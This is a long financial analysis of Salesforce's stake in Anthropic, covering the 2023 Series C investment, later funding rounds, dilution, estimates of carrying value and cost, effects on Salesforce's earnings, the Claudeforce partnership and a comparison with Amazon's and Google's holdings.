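# Salesforce's stake in Anthropic: the 2023 investment, the later rounds, and how it compares with Google's and Amazon's

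## The 2023 investment and the rounds that followed

Salesforce, a San Francisco company that sells software for managing customer relationships, owns a small part of Anthropic, the AI developer behind the Claude models. It bought its first shares in 2023 and has bought more since. As of 31 July 2026, Salesforce valued its stake, roughly half a percent of Anthropic, at about $5.1 billion in its accounts. Anthropic's shares have traded on the stock market since 19 November 2026.

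Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, both former OpenAI executives, founded Anthropic in 2021 with five others. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, defines that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

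Salesforce invested in Anthropic through Salesforce Ventures, its corporate venture arm, which buys minority stakes in younger companies for financial return and business ties. Salesforce (2023) reported that the arm had invested in more than 400 companies since 2009, including Snowflake, DocuSign, Stripe and Zoom.

Anthropic was a private company until November 2026, and private companies raise much of their money in funding rounds, which are named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on). In each round the company sells new shares, usually at a newly agreed price, and that price implies a value for the whole company. The post-money valuation is that value with the new money included, which is why Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) describes the $380 billion as "including the money raised".

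Issuing new shares also reduces the percentage that earlier buyers hold, which is called dilution. Suppose a company with 900 shares sells 100 new ones at $10 each. It raises $1,000 at a post-money valuation of $10,000, and the buyer owns 10%. Later the company sells another 250 shares at $40 each. It now has 1,250 shares and a post-money valuation of $50,000, and the first buyer's 100 shares make up 8% of the company. Those shares have still risen in value from $1,000 to $4,000. To keep the full 10%, the buyer would have had to buy 25 of the new shares for another $1,000.

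### The Series C and the generative AI fund

Salesforce first invested in Anthropic in its $450 million Series C. Anthropic said the venture capital firm Spark Capital led the round and listed Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures among the other investors. *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023), a notice dated 23 May from Spark's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, also lists Menlo Ventures. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark, joined Anthropic's board in connection with the round. Anthropic mentioned no board seat for Salesforce. Salesforce's first investment was roughly $50 million, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s IPO filing means Salesforce’s early AI bet is about to become*. Zoom invested about the same amount.

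Anthropic did not publish a valuation, and the press figures differ. Businessworld cited two. The Information, a technology news site, had reported over $4.1 billion in March, while Anthropic was still seeking the money, and sources told Reuters almost $5 billion. *Anthropic stock*, a page by the private-share marketplace Forge, estimates from Anthropic's charter filings that the Series C was priced at $11.23 a share, for a post-money valuation of $4.55 billion. Subtracting the $450 million of new money leaves $4.1 billion, so The Information was probably reporting the value before the round, and Reuters' sources a rounded-up value after it.

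Salesforce made its investment public eleven weeks before Anthropic announced the Series C round. At TrailblazerDX, its conference for software developers, Salesforce launched a $250 million fund for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. It was the largest fund Salesforce's venture arm had launched up to then. Salesforce wrote that the fund "will initially invest in four companies": Anthropic, Cohere, Hearth.AI and You.com. Salesforce's release is dated only March 2023, but Bloomberg's *Salesforce Launches $250 Million Fund for Generative AI Startups* (2023) gives the day as Tuesday 7 March.

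It is unclear whether Salesforce had already paid by that day. Its own wording was in the future tense. BetaKit's *Cohere among first investments from Salesforce’s new $250 million AI fund*, from a Canadian technology news site, describes the four companies as the first "to receive funding", which could as easily mean money promised as money paid. Salesforce Ventures' *Anthropic’s $13B Series F* (2025) dates the partnership to the Series C in 2023, "when our Generative AI Fund first launched", and its *Behind the Investment* (2026) places the first investment in the Series C "in early 2023". The simplest reading is that Salesforce had committed by early March to a round that Anthropic was still filling and would disclose in May.

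When Salesforce updated its March release in June 2023, it wrote that the fund had most recently announced "further investments in Anthropic and Cohere". This may refer to a second purchase, or only to the May announcement of the first. Either way, the price Salesforce paid per share would hardly change, because Forge lists the same $11.23 for Anthropic's Series B, which it dates to 3 February 2023.

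Salesforce doubled the fund to $500 million in June 2023, and doubled it again to $1 billion about eighteen months after the launch. A year later, Salesforce reported that it had invested over $850 million of this in 35 companies.

### Why Salesforce Ventures invested

Salesforce Ventures gave the fullest explanation in an account it published on 12 February 2026. Its staff began studying the AI market in the summer of 2022, after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, and the launch of ChatGPT that November persuaded them that a larger shift was possible. Together with Salesforce's AI researchers, they concluded that lasting value would at first go to the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They reasoned that deep research expertise was hard to copy and would keep competitors out.

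Anthropic fitted that theory well. Its founders had published influential papers on scaling laws (the regular way models improve with more data and computing power) and on reinforcement learning, and had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Salesforce Ventures' investors first met Dario Amodei in San Francisco in early 2023. By their own account, they liked his talk of reinventing office work but doubted that a clever chatbot could change the economy. He then explained how he expected the model to improve and introduced them to Constitutional AI.

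Constitutional AI is a method of training a model against written principles. The developer writes the principles, and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers and to judge which of two answers is better. The usual method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, took a great deal of human labour. People compared a model's answers, and further training made the kind they preferred more likely. Salesforce Ventures found Constitutional AI more elegant and easier to scale. After testing the approach with Salesforce product teams and with chief information officers at Fortune 500 companies, the firm decided it was "a key selling point" as well as a safety feature, since businesses would want control over the principles their model followed.

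Salesforce Ventures published this account after its investment had already paid off, on the day Anthropic announced a valuation of $380 billion. It gives no details of the tests, such as how many executives took part, what they tried, or whether any preferred a competitor. Salesforce Ventures concedes that the investment "was not obvious" in 2023, when no AI research laboratory had yet become a commercial success.

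Salesforce's explanation at the time was shorter and more general. In March 2023 it wrote that each of the fund's first four companies had shown that it could change business software and people's daily work, using "responsible and trusted development processes". John Somorjai, who ran the venture arm, said the investments fitted its long-standing strategy of backing enterprise technology. In the same release, Daniela Amodei spoke of a shared vision of technology "rooted in safety". Usefulness to businesses and an emphasis on safety were therefore part of the case from the start. Constitutional AI, the tests with technology chiefs and the theory about foundation models appear only in the later account. Their absence from the release is weak evidence that they were not reasons at the time, since a release about four companies had little room for such detail.

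In 2023 Salesforce appears to have been spreading its money and business across several suppliers of a new technology, with Anthropic as one of them. Cohere, another of the four, also develops language models for businesses and competes with Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that on the same Tuesday Salesforce unveiled its own generative tools, called Einstein GPT, which it had integrated with OpenAI's models. The fund later backed Mistral AI, a French model developer. Bloomberg also suggested that minority stakes might matter more to Salesforce because activist investors were pressing the company and large acquisitions seemed to be ruled out, a motive Salesforce did not mention.

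### From Series D to the $65 billion round of May 2026

Salesforce Ventures says it has invested in every Anthropic round from the Series C to the Series G. Outside evidence varies by round and is thinnest for the Series D.

In December 2023, *Anthropic to Raise $750 Million in Menlo Ventures-Led Deal* (Heeter, Gardizy and Mascarenhas) reported that Anthropic was in talks to raise $750 million at a pre-money valuation of $15 billion, more than three times its valuation that spring. One source for the article thought the final valuation could top $18 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $750 Million, Led by Menlo Ventures* (2023) put it at "as much as $18.4 billion". A Reuters source said $18.4 billion was the pre-money valuation, but Forge lists it as post-money, which is more likely. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, later reported that Anthropic had secured the deal.

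The evidence that Salesforce took part in the Series D comes from Salesforce itself, and Anthropic appears to have made no announcement of its own. Forge lists the round in three parts, dated between October 2023 and March 2024, and does not name Salesforce as a key investor in any of them. It also leaves out Menlo, so its lists are clearly incomplete.

Anthropic (2025) also confirmed that Salesforce Ventures took part in the Series E. Anthropic (2025) listed about twenty investors in the Series F, and Anthropic (2026) listed more than thirty in the Series G, but neither list included Salesforce Ventures. Salesforce Ventures published a post on the day of each announcement saying it had taken part. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's announcements, which listed only "significant investors". Salesforce Ventures was most likely left out because Salesforce's purchases were small next to rounds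 of $13 billion and $30 billion.

The amounts and valuations below come from Anthropic, except for the Series C valuation, which is Forge's estimate, and the Series D figures, which come from press reports.

| Round | Date | Amount raised | Post-money valuation | Does Anthropic's announcement name Salesforce Ventures? | Does Salesforce say it took part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series C | 23 May 2023 | $450 million | about $4.55 billion | Yes | Yes |
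| Series D | Talks reported December 2023 | $750 million | up to $18.4 billion | No announcement known | Yes |
| Series E | 3 March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Series F | 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | No | Yes |
| Series G | 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | No | Yes |
| Series H | 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | No | Its February 2026 statement stops at Series G |

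Salesforce's participation in the Series H, the last row, is unconfirmed. On 1 June 2026 Bloomberg reported, according to The Next Web's summary, that Salesforce had "continued investing in every subsequent round" after its first cheque. Taken literally, that includes the Series H, which had closed only days before. But the phrase closely resembles what Salesforce Ventures had written in February, when the Series G was the latest round. Bloomberg may have had separate information about the Series H, or may have repeated a three-month-old claim. Anthropic (2026) did not name Salesforce Ventures among the Series H investors, but its list again covered only significant investors, so Salesforce may have taken part without being named.

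The valuations in the table also make an early investor's gain look larger than it was. Between the Series C and the Series H, Anthropic's valuation rose about 212-fold, but on Forge's figures the share price rose only about 52-fold, from $11.23 to $589.01. Dilution accounts for the difference. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives roughly 405 million shares in May 2023 and 1.64 billion three years later. An investor who held 1% of Anthropic after the Series C and bought nothing more would have held about a quarter of a percent after the Series H. Salesforce slowed that decline by buying again in later rounds, but at much higher prices of $56.09 a share in the Series E, $140.97 in the Series F and $259.14 in the Series G.

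## How large the stake is: money invested, recorded value and share of the company

The size of Salesforce's stake can mean the cash it has invested, the value recorded in its accounts (the carrying value) or the percentage of Anthropic it owns. Salesforce discloses enough to calculate the carrying value, but it has not published the amount invested or the percentage owned. Its accounts and Anthropic's share prices suggest that it has invested between $0.4 billion and $1.1 billion in total.

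### The recorded value

Salesforce calls its minority holdings in other companies "strategic investments". In its results for the quarter to 31 July, Salesforce (2026) valued this portfolio at $11,324 million, up from $7,591 million on 31 January. According to the notes to the accounts, Anthropic made up approximately 45% of the portfolio in July (about $5.1 billion) and 22% in January (about $1.7 billion). Since Salesforce rounds these percentages to whole numbers, the July value could be between $5.04 billion and $5.15 billion.

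On 1 June, Bloomberg reported that Salesforce's stake was worth approximately $5 billion, according to The Next Web. Salesforce's accounts three months later showed a figure close to that. Salesforce has never confirmed the same report's figure of roughly $50 million for its first investment.

Until the listing, Anthropic's shares had no market price, so Salesforce valued them under an accounting rule called the measurement alternative. Under this rule, an investor records its shares at cost and changes that value only when the same or a similar share of the company is sold at a new price, or when the investment is impaired, meaning that it has lost value. For example, if an investor pays $50 million for shares and no similar shares are sold for two years, its accounts still show $50 million. If the company then sells similar shares at five times the price, the investor raises the value to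 $250 million and records an unrealized gain of $200 million.

The rule leaves room for judgement, because new shares often carry different rights from old ones. Salesforce lists several methods for such cases, including one that treats all classes of share as equally valuable and an option pricing model that can give each class its own value. It does not say which method it used for Anthropic.

The January value already included most of the price rise that came with the Series G in February. According to Forge's figures, the share price rose 84% from the Series F to the Series G. If Salesforce had still been using the Series F price in January, the new round would have added about $1.4 billion to its $1.7 billion stake, but it recorded a gain on Anthropic of only about $0.3 billion between February and April. Salesforce had evidently already raised the value to roughly 85% of the Series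 G price, based on an earlier transaction that its accounts do not identify.

### The money invested

Salesforce does not publish what it has paid for individual holdings, but its accounts allow an estimate for the six months to 31 July 2026. The carrying value rose by about $3.4 billion in that time. Salesforce attributes $3.0 billion of its unrealized gains to Anthropic, and the rest of the rise should be newly bought shares. The published figures are rounded, and the subtraction magnifies the error:

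| $ million | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying value, 31 July (44.5%, 45%, 45.5% of 11,324) | 5,039 | 5,096 | 5,152 |
| Less carrying value, 31 January (22.5%, 22%, 21.5% of 7,591) | 1,708 | 1,670 | 1,632 |
| Rise | 3,331 | 3,426 | 3,520 |
| Less unrealized gains on Anthropic | 3,050 | 3,000 | 2,950 |
| New money | 281 | 426 | 570 |

Salesforce therefore put roughly $300 million to $600 million into Anthropic in half a year, at least five times its reported first investment. This estimate is plausible because Salesforce spent $1,283 million on all its strategic investments in the same period.

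The estimate assumes that Salesforce sold no Anthropic shares in those months, and its reported sales are consistent with that. From February to April, Salesforce received $415 million for investments it had carried on its books at about $65 million. Anthropic shares could not have produced such a profit, because Salesforce already carried them at close to their new price. From May to July, it received $179 million from sales and gained only about $4 million. Selling Anthropic shares at the May price would have produced a large gain.

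#### February or May?

The accounts also go a long way towards settling whether Salesforce bought shares in the Series H in May, which it has not confirmed.

Salesforce's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to 30 April, reports without naming Anthropic that two private holdings together made up 37% of a $7,772 million portfolio, up from 35% on 31 January. The July accounts identify the January pair as Anthropic, at 22%, and another company, at 13%. If the April pair is the same, its combined value rose by about $220 million over the quarter. The gain on Anthropic alone was about $300 million, so little or none of the increase can have come from new investment. Even if the figures were rounded in the way that allows for the largest investment, Salesforce can have added only about $100 million in February, as long as the other holding kept its value.

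Salesforce therefore almost certainly invested most of the new money between May and July, most likely in Anthropic's Series H of 28 May. If it had invested all of it earlier, the other holding would have had to shrink by more than $300 million between January and April. But across the whole portfolio, Salesforce recorded only $112 million of impairments and downward adjustments in that quarter, and the investments it sold had been carried at only about $65 million.

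The exact split between the February and May purchases is less certain, but Forge's prices offer a second way to estimate it. Anthropic's share price rose 127% from the Series G to the Series H, and Salesforce gained $2.7 billion on its Anthropic stake from May to July. A stake worth about $2.1 billion before the May round would have produced that gain. By this method, Salesforce paid nearly $0.3 billion in May and about $0.15 billion in February. The two estimates could agree if the other holding lost some value in the spring, and the May purchase is larger in both.

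#### The total since 2023

The total cost of the stake is harder to determine, because the amounts Salesforce invested in the Series D, E and F are unknown. At the Series H price of $589.01, a $5.1 billion stake is about 8.7 million shares. The first $50 million bought about 4.5 million shares at Forge's Series C price of $11.23, and the 2026 purchases added roughly 0.5 to 1.2 million. That leaves 3 to 3.7 million shares from the Series D, E and F, which would have cost between $90 million and $520 million at those rounds' prices of about $30 to $141 per share.

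The three parts add up to a cost of $0.4 billion to $1.1 billion. This range relies on Bloomberg's figure for the first investment and on Forge's prices, and it assumes that Salesforce valued all its shares at the Series H price. On these figures, the stake was worth five to twelve times its cost by the end of July.

### The share of the company

Salesforce has not said what share of Anthropic it owns. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't have to give the figure either, because US rules require a company to list only outside holders with more than 5%. Dividing the carrying value of $5.1 billion by the Series H valuation of $965 billion gives an estimate of 0.53%.

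That division works only if both figures use the same price and count shares in the same way. The May round set both prices, but Salesforce may have valued its older classes of shares below $589.01. If so, it owns more than 0.53% of the company. A large discount is unlikely, because Forge lists every class of Anthropic's preferred shares as convertible one for one into ordinary shares.

In 2023, Salesforce's share of Anthropic was about twice as large. An investment of $50 million bought 1.1% of the company at Forge's post-money valuation of $4.55 billion. At the valuations reported in the press that spring, it would have bought between 1.0% and 1.2%. Without later purchases, dilution would have cut the 1.1% to about 0.27% by the end of May 2026, so those purchases gave Salesforce roughly twice the share it would otherwise have had.

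### Two press claims

The 4.5 million shares that Salesforce bought for $50 million in 2023 were worth about $2.6 billion at the Series H price, a 52-fold increase. They make up about half of its stake. The Next Web wrote that the original $50 million "has grown roughly 100-fold", but that figure is the value of the whole stake, including shares bought in later rounds, divided by the cost of the first purchase.

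The same Next Web article valued Zoom's stake at about $1.3 billion, roughly 25 times the approximately $51 million Zoom invested in the Series C. Salesforce and Zoom bought at the same price in that round, so they should have made the same return on that purchase, but the figures are 100-fold for Salesforce and 25-fold for Zoom. Zoom's Series C shares would have been worth $2.7 billion at the Series H price and $1.2 billion at the February price, which is much closer to the published figure. The article appears to have compared a May value for Salesforce with a Zoom value based on an earlier price, although Zoom may also have sold some of its shares.

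The other claim, that Anthropic made up "roughly two-thirds" of Salesforce's strategic portfolio after the May round, is too high. It comes from dividing the new $5 billion value by the portfolio's $7.8 billion total at the end of April, which still included Anthropic at its old value of about $2 billion. Updating Anthropic's value in the total brings the portfolio to about $10.8 billion and Anthropic's share to 46%. Salesforce's own figure for July was 45%.

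### Since the listing

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has evidently split its shares since May, so this price isn't directly comparable with the earlier $589.01. There were about 1.64 billion shares in May. *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Amazon's 1.94 billion shares as 14.6% of the company, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion. The new shares sold in November explain only a small part of that increase.

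Comparing valuations is safer than comparing share prices, which depend heavily on the split ratio. Lichtenberg reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share. About $105 billion of this was new money from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale, so the existing holders' shares were worth about $1.4 trillion, 45% more than in May. If Salesforce neither bought nor sold after July, its stake was worth about $7.4 billion at the listing price. Because the $1.5 trillion is rounded, the stake could have been worth between $7.1 billion and $7.6 billion.

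After the listing, Salesforce owned about 0.67% of Anthropic's existing shares, which is the figure comparable with the published percentages for Amazon and Google. The 13.3 billion existing shares were worth only $1.1 trillion at $83 each, so the $1.5 trillion valuation presumably also includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, such as those for employees and holders of its convertible notes (loans that can be turned into shares). If those shares are counted too, Salesforce owned about 0.49%.

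The only later price available comes from a weak source, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author. The article, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November and links to Yahoo Finance. At that price, the stake would be worth about $7.9 billion.

Salesforce may have sold some shares in the offering. Anthropic (2026) announced that unnamed "certain selling stockholders" had sold 23.6 million shares for just under $2 billion. Even if Salesforce had been the only seller, it would have kept almost three-quarters of its stake. Any lock-up, a period after a listing in which existing shareholders agree not to sell, would affect how soon it can sell the rest. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual. Anthropic's announcements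 of the pricing and the closing do not mention lock-up terms.

Salesforce's latest results, published on 2 December, cover the quarter to 31 October, before the listing. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives no figure for the stake, but the profit it reports limits how much Salesforce can have raised the stake's recorded value. Revenue was $11.6 billion, the operating margin 22.8% and net income $2.03 billion. If interest, other income and the tax rate were close to those of the previous quarter, the whole investment portfolio gained only $0.3 billion to $0.4 billion. Unless large losses on other investments offset a bigger gain on Anthropic, Salesforce still recorded its Anthropic stake at about $5.1 billion to $5.5 billion at the end of October.

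The listing also changes the accounting, because Salesforce records publicly traded shares at market value every quarter. The measurement alternative therefore no longer applies to its Anthropic shares. Salesforce's accounts for 31 January 2027 will be the first to value the stake at the market price.

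## What Salesforce gets from the stake: investment gains and a business relationship

A strategic stake is a shareholding that a company keeps partly to help its own business, for instance by staying close to a supplier or learning about a new technology. A purely financial investor cares only about the return and sells when it expects a better one elsewhere. Salesforce calls all its minority holdings "strategic investments", so the label doesn't show which kind the Anthropic stake is. The stake has brought Salesforce a large paper profit, and Salesforce also does a growing amount of business with Anthropic, though it is much less clear that this business depends on the stake.

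### The effect on earnings

In the quarter to 31 July 2026, Salesforce recorded gains of $2,613 million on its strategic investments. Its Anthropic stake gained about $2.7 billion, which small net losses on other investments partly offset. Salesforce reported adjusted earnings of $5.90 a share, about twice the $2.91 of a year earlier, and attributed $2.53 of that to investment gains. The adjusted figure excludes some costs, such as staff pay in shares, but includes investment gains.

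Without the gains, adjusted profit was $3.37 a share, 16% more than a year earlier. That growth came from Salesforce buying back its own stock, which cut the average number of shares from 962 million to 821 million. Total adjusted profit without the gains works out to about $2.77 billion, slightly below the $2.80 billion of a year earlier. Operating income, the profit from the business itself before interest and tax, was flat at $2.33 billion.

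The gain arose because other investors paid a higher price for Anthropic's shares in May, and is unrelated to Salesforce's software sales. It also brought in no cash. In the cash flow statement, which opencapital.sh reproduces, Salesforce starts with net income of $3.5 billion, then subtracts the investment gains and makes other adjustments to arrive at $1.3 billion in cash from operations.

Analysts had expected earnings of $3.27 a share on average, according to 杨 (Yang) in *Salesforce大涨！“软件末日”终结*, a Chinese report on the results. Salesforce beat that by $2.63, and investment gains made up all but 10 cents of the difference. It also raised its full-year forecast of adjusted earnings by about $2.60 a share, roughly $2.50 of which was the gain it had just recorded.

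The stake mattered much less to earnings in the following quarter, which ended on 31 October. Xinhua reported adjusted earnings of $4.14 a share, up 27%. The portfolio's estimated gain was $0.3 billion to $0.4 billion, or about 30 to 40 cents a share. The 27% growth figure also needs correcting for the previous year's gain on strategic investments, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reported as $263 million, or about 21 cents a share.

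| Adjusted earnings per share | Quarter to 31 July 2026 | Quarter to 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $5.90 | $4.14 |
| From investment gains | $2.53 | about $0.30 to $0.40 (estimate) |
| Remainder | $3.37 | about $3.75 to $3.85 |
| Remainder a year earlier | $2.91 | about $3.04 |

The business did improve here. The remainder grew by roughly 8% in total, and by about a quarter per share because there were fewer shares.

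#### After the listing

While Anthropic was private, most of the stake's gain in 2026 came in a single quarter, when a funding round set a new price. With the stake valued at the market price each quarter, Salesforce's profit will rise and fall with Anthropic's stock, even if Salesforce sells no shares.

The first such valuation, on 31 January 2027, could have a large effect on Salesforce's reported profit. If Anthropic's shares are at the listing price of $83 that day, Salesforce will record a gain of around $2 billion over the stake's estimated October value, or about $1.80 to $2.20 a share after tax. If they are below roughly $60, it will record a loss. For comparison, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Salesforce forecast $3.39 to $3.41 a share for the quarter. Salesforce's August forecasts assumed no change in the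 value of its investments, on the grounds that nobody can predict it, and the December forecast presumably does the same.

After that, each 10% move in Anthropic's stock from the listing price would change Salesforce's adjusted earnings by about 70 cents a share, about a fifth of what Salesforce expects to earn in the current quarter from everything else.

### What the two companies sell each other

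Salesforce uses Claude mainly in Slack, its workplace messaging service, and in Agentforce, its product for building and running AI agents. In October 2025, the companies expanded their partnership to offer Claude to Agentforce customers in regulated industries such as finance and health care. Because these customers need assurance about where their data goes, Salesforce runs Claude inside its own security boundary through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting out AI models.

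Salesforce and Anthropic expanded their relationship again on 26 August 2026, the day Salesforce reported its July-quarter results. Under the name Claudeforce, they announced a plugin that lets salespeople work with their Salesforce data without leaving Claude (Salesforce, 2026). It has 37 ready-made skills, such as preparing for a meeting or checking whether a deal is in trouble. A salesperson might ask which of this quarter's deals have stalled. Claude reads the records in Salesforce, reasons about them and proposes updates. Salesforce then applies the customer's existing permissions and business rules to any change.

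The same announcement made Claude the default model in Slack. It is also the default in two Agentforce products, Vibes and Coworker.

Salesforce and Anthropic pay each other, but they have disclosed little about the amounts. The best-known figure comes from Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, who said the company would spend $300 million in 2026 on Anthropic tokens, the fragments of text by which AI developers measure and charge for use. That is six times Salesforce's reported first investment in Anthropic, but less than 1% of Salesforce's annual running costs, which were $17.8 billion in the first half of the year.

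In return, Anthropic is a customer of Salesforce. It keeps its customer records in Salesforce's software and uses Slack for internal work, along with Salesforce's security, backup and testing tools. The announcement gives no prices.

Claudeforce adds customers as a third source of money. Yang reports that Mike Spencer, a Salesforce finance executive, told an interviewer that both companies charge for usage when a customer accesses Salesforce data through Claude. Spencer also expected the plugin to move customers to more expensive Salesforce subscriptions. Whether and how the two companies divide the income is not public.

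Salesforce's revenue from products that use Claude is also hard to isolate. Annual recurring revenue from the Agentforce category, which now includes Slack's assistant, Slackbot, passed $1.5 billion in July. That is about 3% of Salesforce's expected revenue for the year, and some of it comes from products running on other companies' models. Salesforce also estimates that Slackbot saves its employees 8.1 million hours a year, about what 4,500 people work in that time. If that is even roughly right, Claude is worth a good deal to Salesforce as a tool, apart from the value of the shares.

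### A supplier that is also a rival

Anthropic also threatens Salesforce. For most of 2026, investors worried that AI agents would replace business software. Companies usually pay for this software per employee who uses it. If an agent does the work of ten salespeople, the customer needs fewer subscriptions, and if the agent can build its own tools, the customer may need none. The popular name for this fear is the "SaaSpocalypse", a play on SaaS, or "software as a service" (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce scoffs at SaaSpocalypse fears with a crushing earnings beat*).

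Anthropic helped set off a sharp fall in software shares in early February 2026 when it released plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, that handled tasks in law, sales and marketing. Salesforce built its business on sales software. Claudeforce poses a similar risk, since a salesperson who spends the day in Claude may come to see Salesforce as little more than a database.

In December 2025, before the sell-off, Benioff called it a "false narrative" that language models had put Salesforce's core business in jeopardy, according to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*. Salesforce's results since then partly support him. Revenue grew by 11% in the July quarter and 13% in the October quarter, although acquisitions contributed part of that growth.

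Salesforce's shares still fell. The company had a market value of $247.9 billion on 31 October 2025, according to opencapital.sh's *Salesforce CRM Q3 2026 earnings*, or about $260 a share. On 26 August 2026 the shares closed at $205.62, even after a 26% recovery in a month. They rose as much as another 14% in after-hours trading, following the results and the Claudeforce announcement. On 2 December they dropped more than 10% after hours, when Salesforce's forecast disappointed analysts.

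#### Is the stake a hedge?

The Anthropic stake can be seen as a hedge, an investment that gains value when something else its owner has loses value. If AI agents take business from Salesforce, Anthropic will likely be among the winners, and Salesforce's shares in it would make up for some of the lost business. The stake would fall in value if the agents disappoint, but Salesforce's software business would be safer.

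The stake is far too small for this purpose. At the August closing price, Salesforce's roughly 823 million shares were worth about $169 billion, so a $5.1 billion stake was 3% of the company's market value. The recovery in the month before the results had added some $35 billion to that market value, about seven times the value of the stake. To make up for a 10% fall in Salesforce's shares, the stake would have had to gain $17 billion, which would have required Anthropic to be worth more than $4 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May.

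The past year also suggests that the stake is a weak hedge. Between October 2025 and late August 2026, Salesforce's shareholders lost about $54 a share, or $45 billion on the shares that remained after the buybacks. Salesforce's entire gain on Anthropic since 2023 was at most $4.7 billion by the end of July, enough to cover about a tenth of that loss. A hedge should have paid off in this period, because Anthropic did extremely well while investors feared for Salesforce.

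The two also may not keep moving in opposite directions. Salesforce's shares jumped on the evening it announced closer ties with Anthropic. It released strong results at the same time, so the jump can't be credited to Claudeforce alone, but investors did not treat the partnership as bad news. The more Salesforce's products depend on Claude, the more a setback for Anthropic would hurt both the stake and the business. "Hedge" therefore fairly describes the direction of the bet in one scenario, but it poorly describes what the stake protects.

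### Did the stake bring about the partnership?

Salesforce invested in 2023, and the larger product agreements followed in 2025 and 2026, so the stake may have helped bring about the business relationship. But many companies that own no part of Anthropic also buy Claude, and Salesforce needed good models for its own products anyway.

Salesforce's dealings with OpenAI are the closest comparison available, and they indicate that Salesforce does not need a large stake in an AI company to launch a product like Claudeforce with it. Salesforce was already using OpenAI's models when it announced its first investment in Anthropic. On 2 December 2026, Salesforce (2026) and OpenAI introduced ChatGPTforce, which closely resembles Claudeforce but is a plugin for ChatGPT, with skills for sales and marketing teams. OpenAI adds that Salesforce will build more products with OpenAI's models and make more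 use of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex itself. Wheatley mentions a similar integration with Microsoft's Copilot. Any stake Salesforce has in OpenAI is small by comparison, since no private holding other than Anthropic made up more than a tenth of Salesforce's portfolio in July.

Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* quotes Benioff in December 2025 calling the models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic "all just commodities" that Salesforce could swap in and out. He said the cheapest was the best one for Salesforce. This was partly a message to investors, who wanted to hear that Salesforce didn't depend on any one supplier, and it fits poorly with the decision eight months later to make Claude the default throughout Slack.

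That default is the best evidence of special treatment for Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell whether Salesforce chose Claude because it owned shares, because the investment had brought the two companies' engineers together, or because Claude performed better at the price.

The shares alone give Salesforce little reason to favour Claude. Suppose investors value each dollar of Anthropic's annual sales at $20. Salesforce's $300 million of spending would then add $6 billion to Anthropic's value, and a 0.5% stake would gain $30 million, a tenth of what Salesforce spent. A cheaper or better model from a competitor would easily outweigh that gain. Personal contacts or early access to new models are more plausible influences, but confirming this would require knowing the terms on which Salesforce buys Claude, which neither company has announced.

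## How the stake compares with Google's and Amazon's, and what influence it gives

Amazon and Google each own at least twenty times as much of Anthropic as Salesforce does. They also rent it computing power, sell Claude to their cloud customers and offer competing models. The Amazon and Google figures below come mostly from Anthropic's final prospectus, as Lichtenberg and Zinner report it. The Salesforce figures are estimates, except for its planned spending.

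| | Amazon | Google | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | about $18 billion | about $33 billion, including $10 billion at the listing | $0.4 billion to $1.1 billion |
| Form | Convertible notes and non-voting shares | Non-voting shares, some from converted notes | Shares bought in funding rounds |
| Ownership share after the listing | 14.6%, or 23.6% if all notes convert | 13.4% | about 0.67% |
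| Value at the listing price | $161 billion, plus $128 billion in unconverted notes | $147 billion | about $7.4 billion |
| Votes on general matters | None | None | about 0.5%, if its shares carry votes |
| Executive on the board | No | No | No |
| Main commercial contract | Anthropic will spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 | Anthropic will spend at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Salesforce expected to spend $300 million on Claude in 2026 |

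Amazon's stake is about 22 times the size of Salesforce's, and Google's is about 20 times. If Amazon converted all its notes, its stake would be 39 times Salesforce's. Dividing the 14.7% and 13.7% that Anthropic projected shortly before the listing by Salesforce's estimated 0.53% in May gives higher ratios of 28 and 26, but those percentages aren't directly comparable.

### How Amazon's notes work

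Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans it could exchange for shares at a price the two companies agreed in advance. The notes gave Amazon a claim to repayment ahead of shareholders if Anthropic failed, and the option to take shares if it did well.

Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note. At the lower price, $1 million of notes converts into about 478,000 shares, worth $39.7 million at the listing price of $83. At the higher price, the same amount converts into about 198,000 shares, worth $16.4 million.

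Salesforce got an even better price in 2023. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic split its shares ten for one in September, so Forge's Series C price of $11.23 equals about $1.12 in today's shares. Salesforce's first purchase had therefore grown 74-fold by the listing. Amazon's stake is much larger because Amazon invested $8 billion early on, 160 times Salesforce's reported first investment of $50 million.

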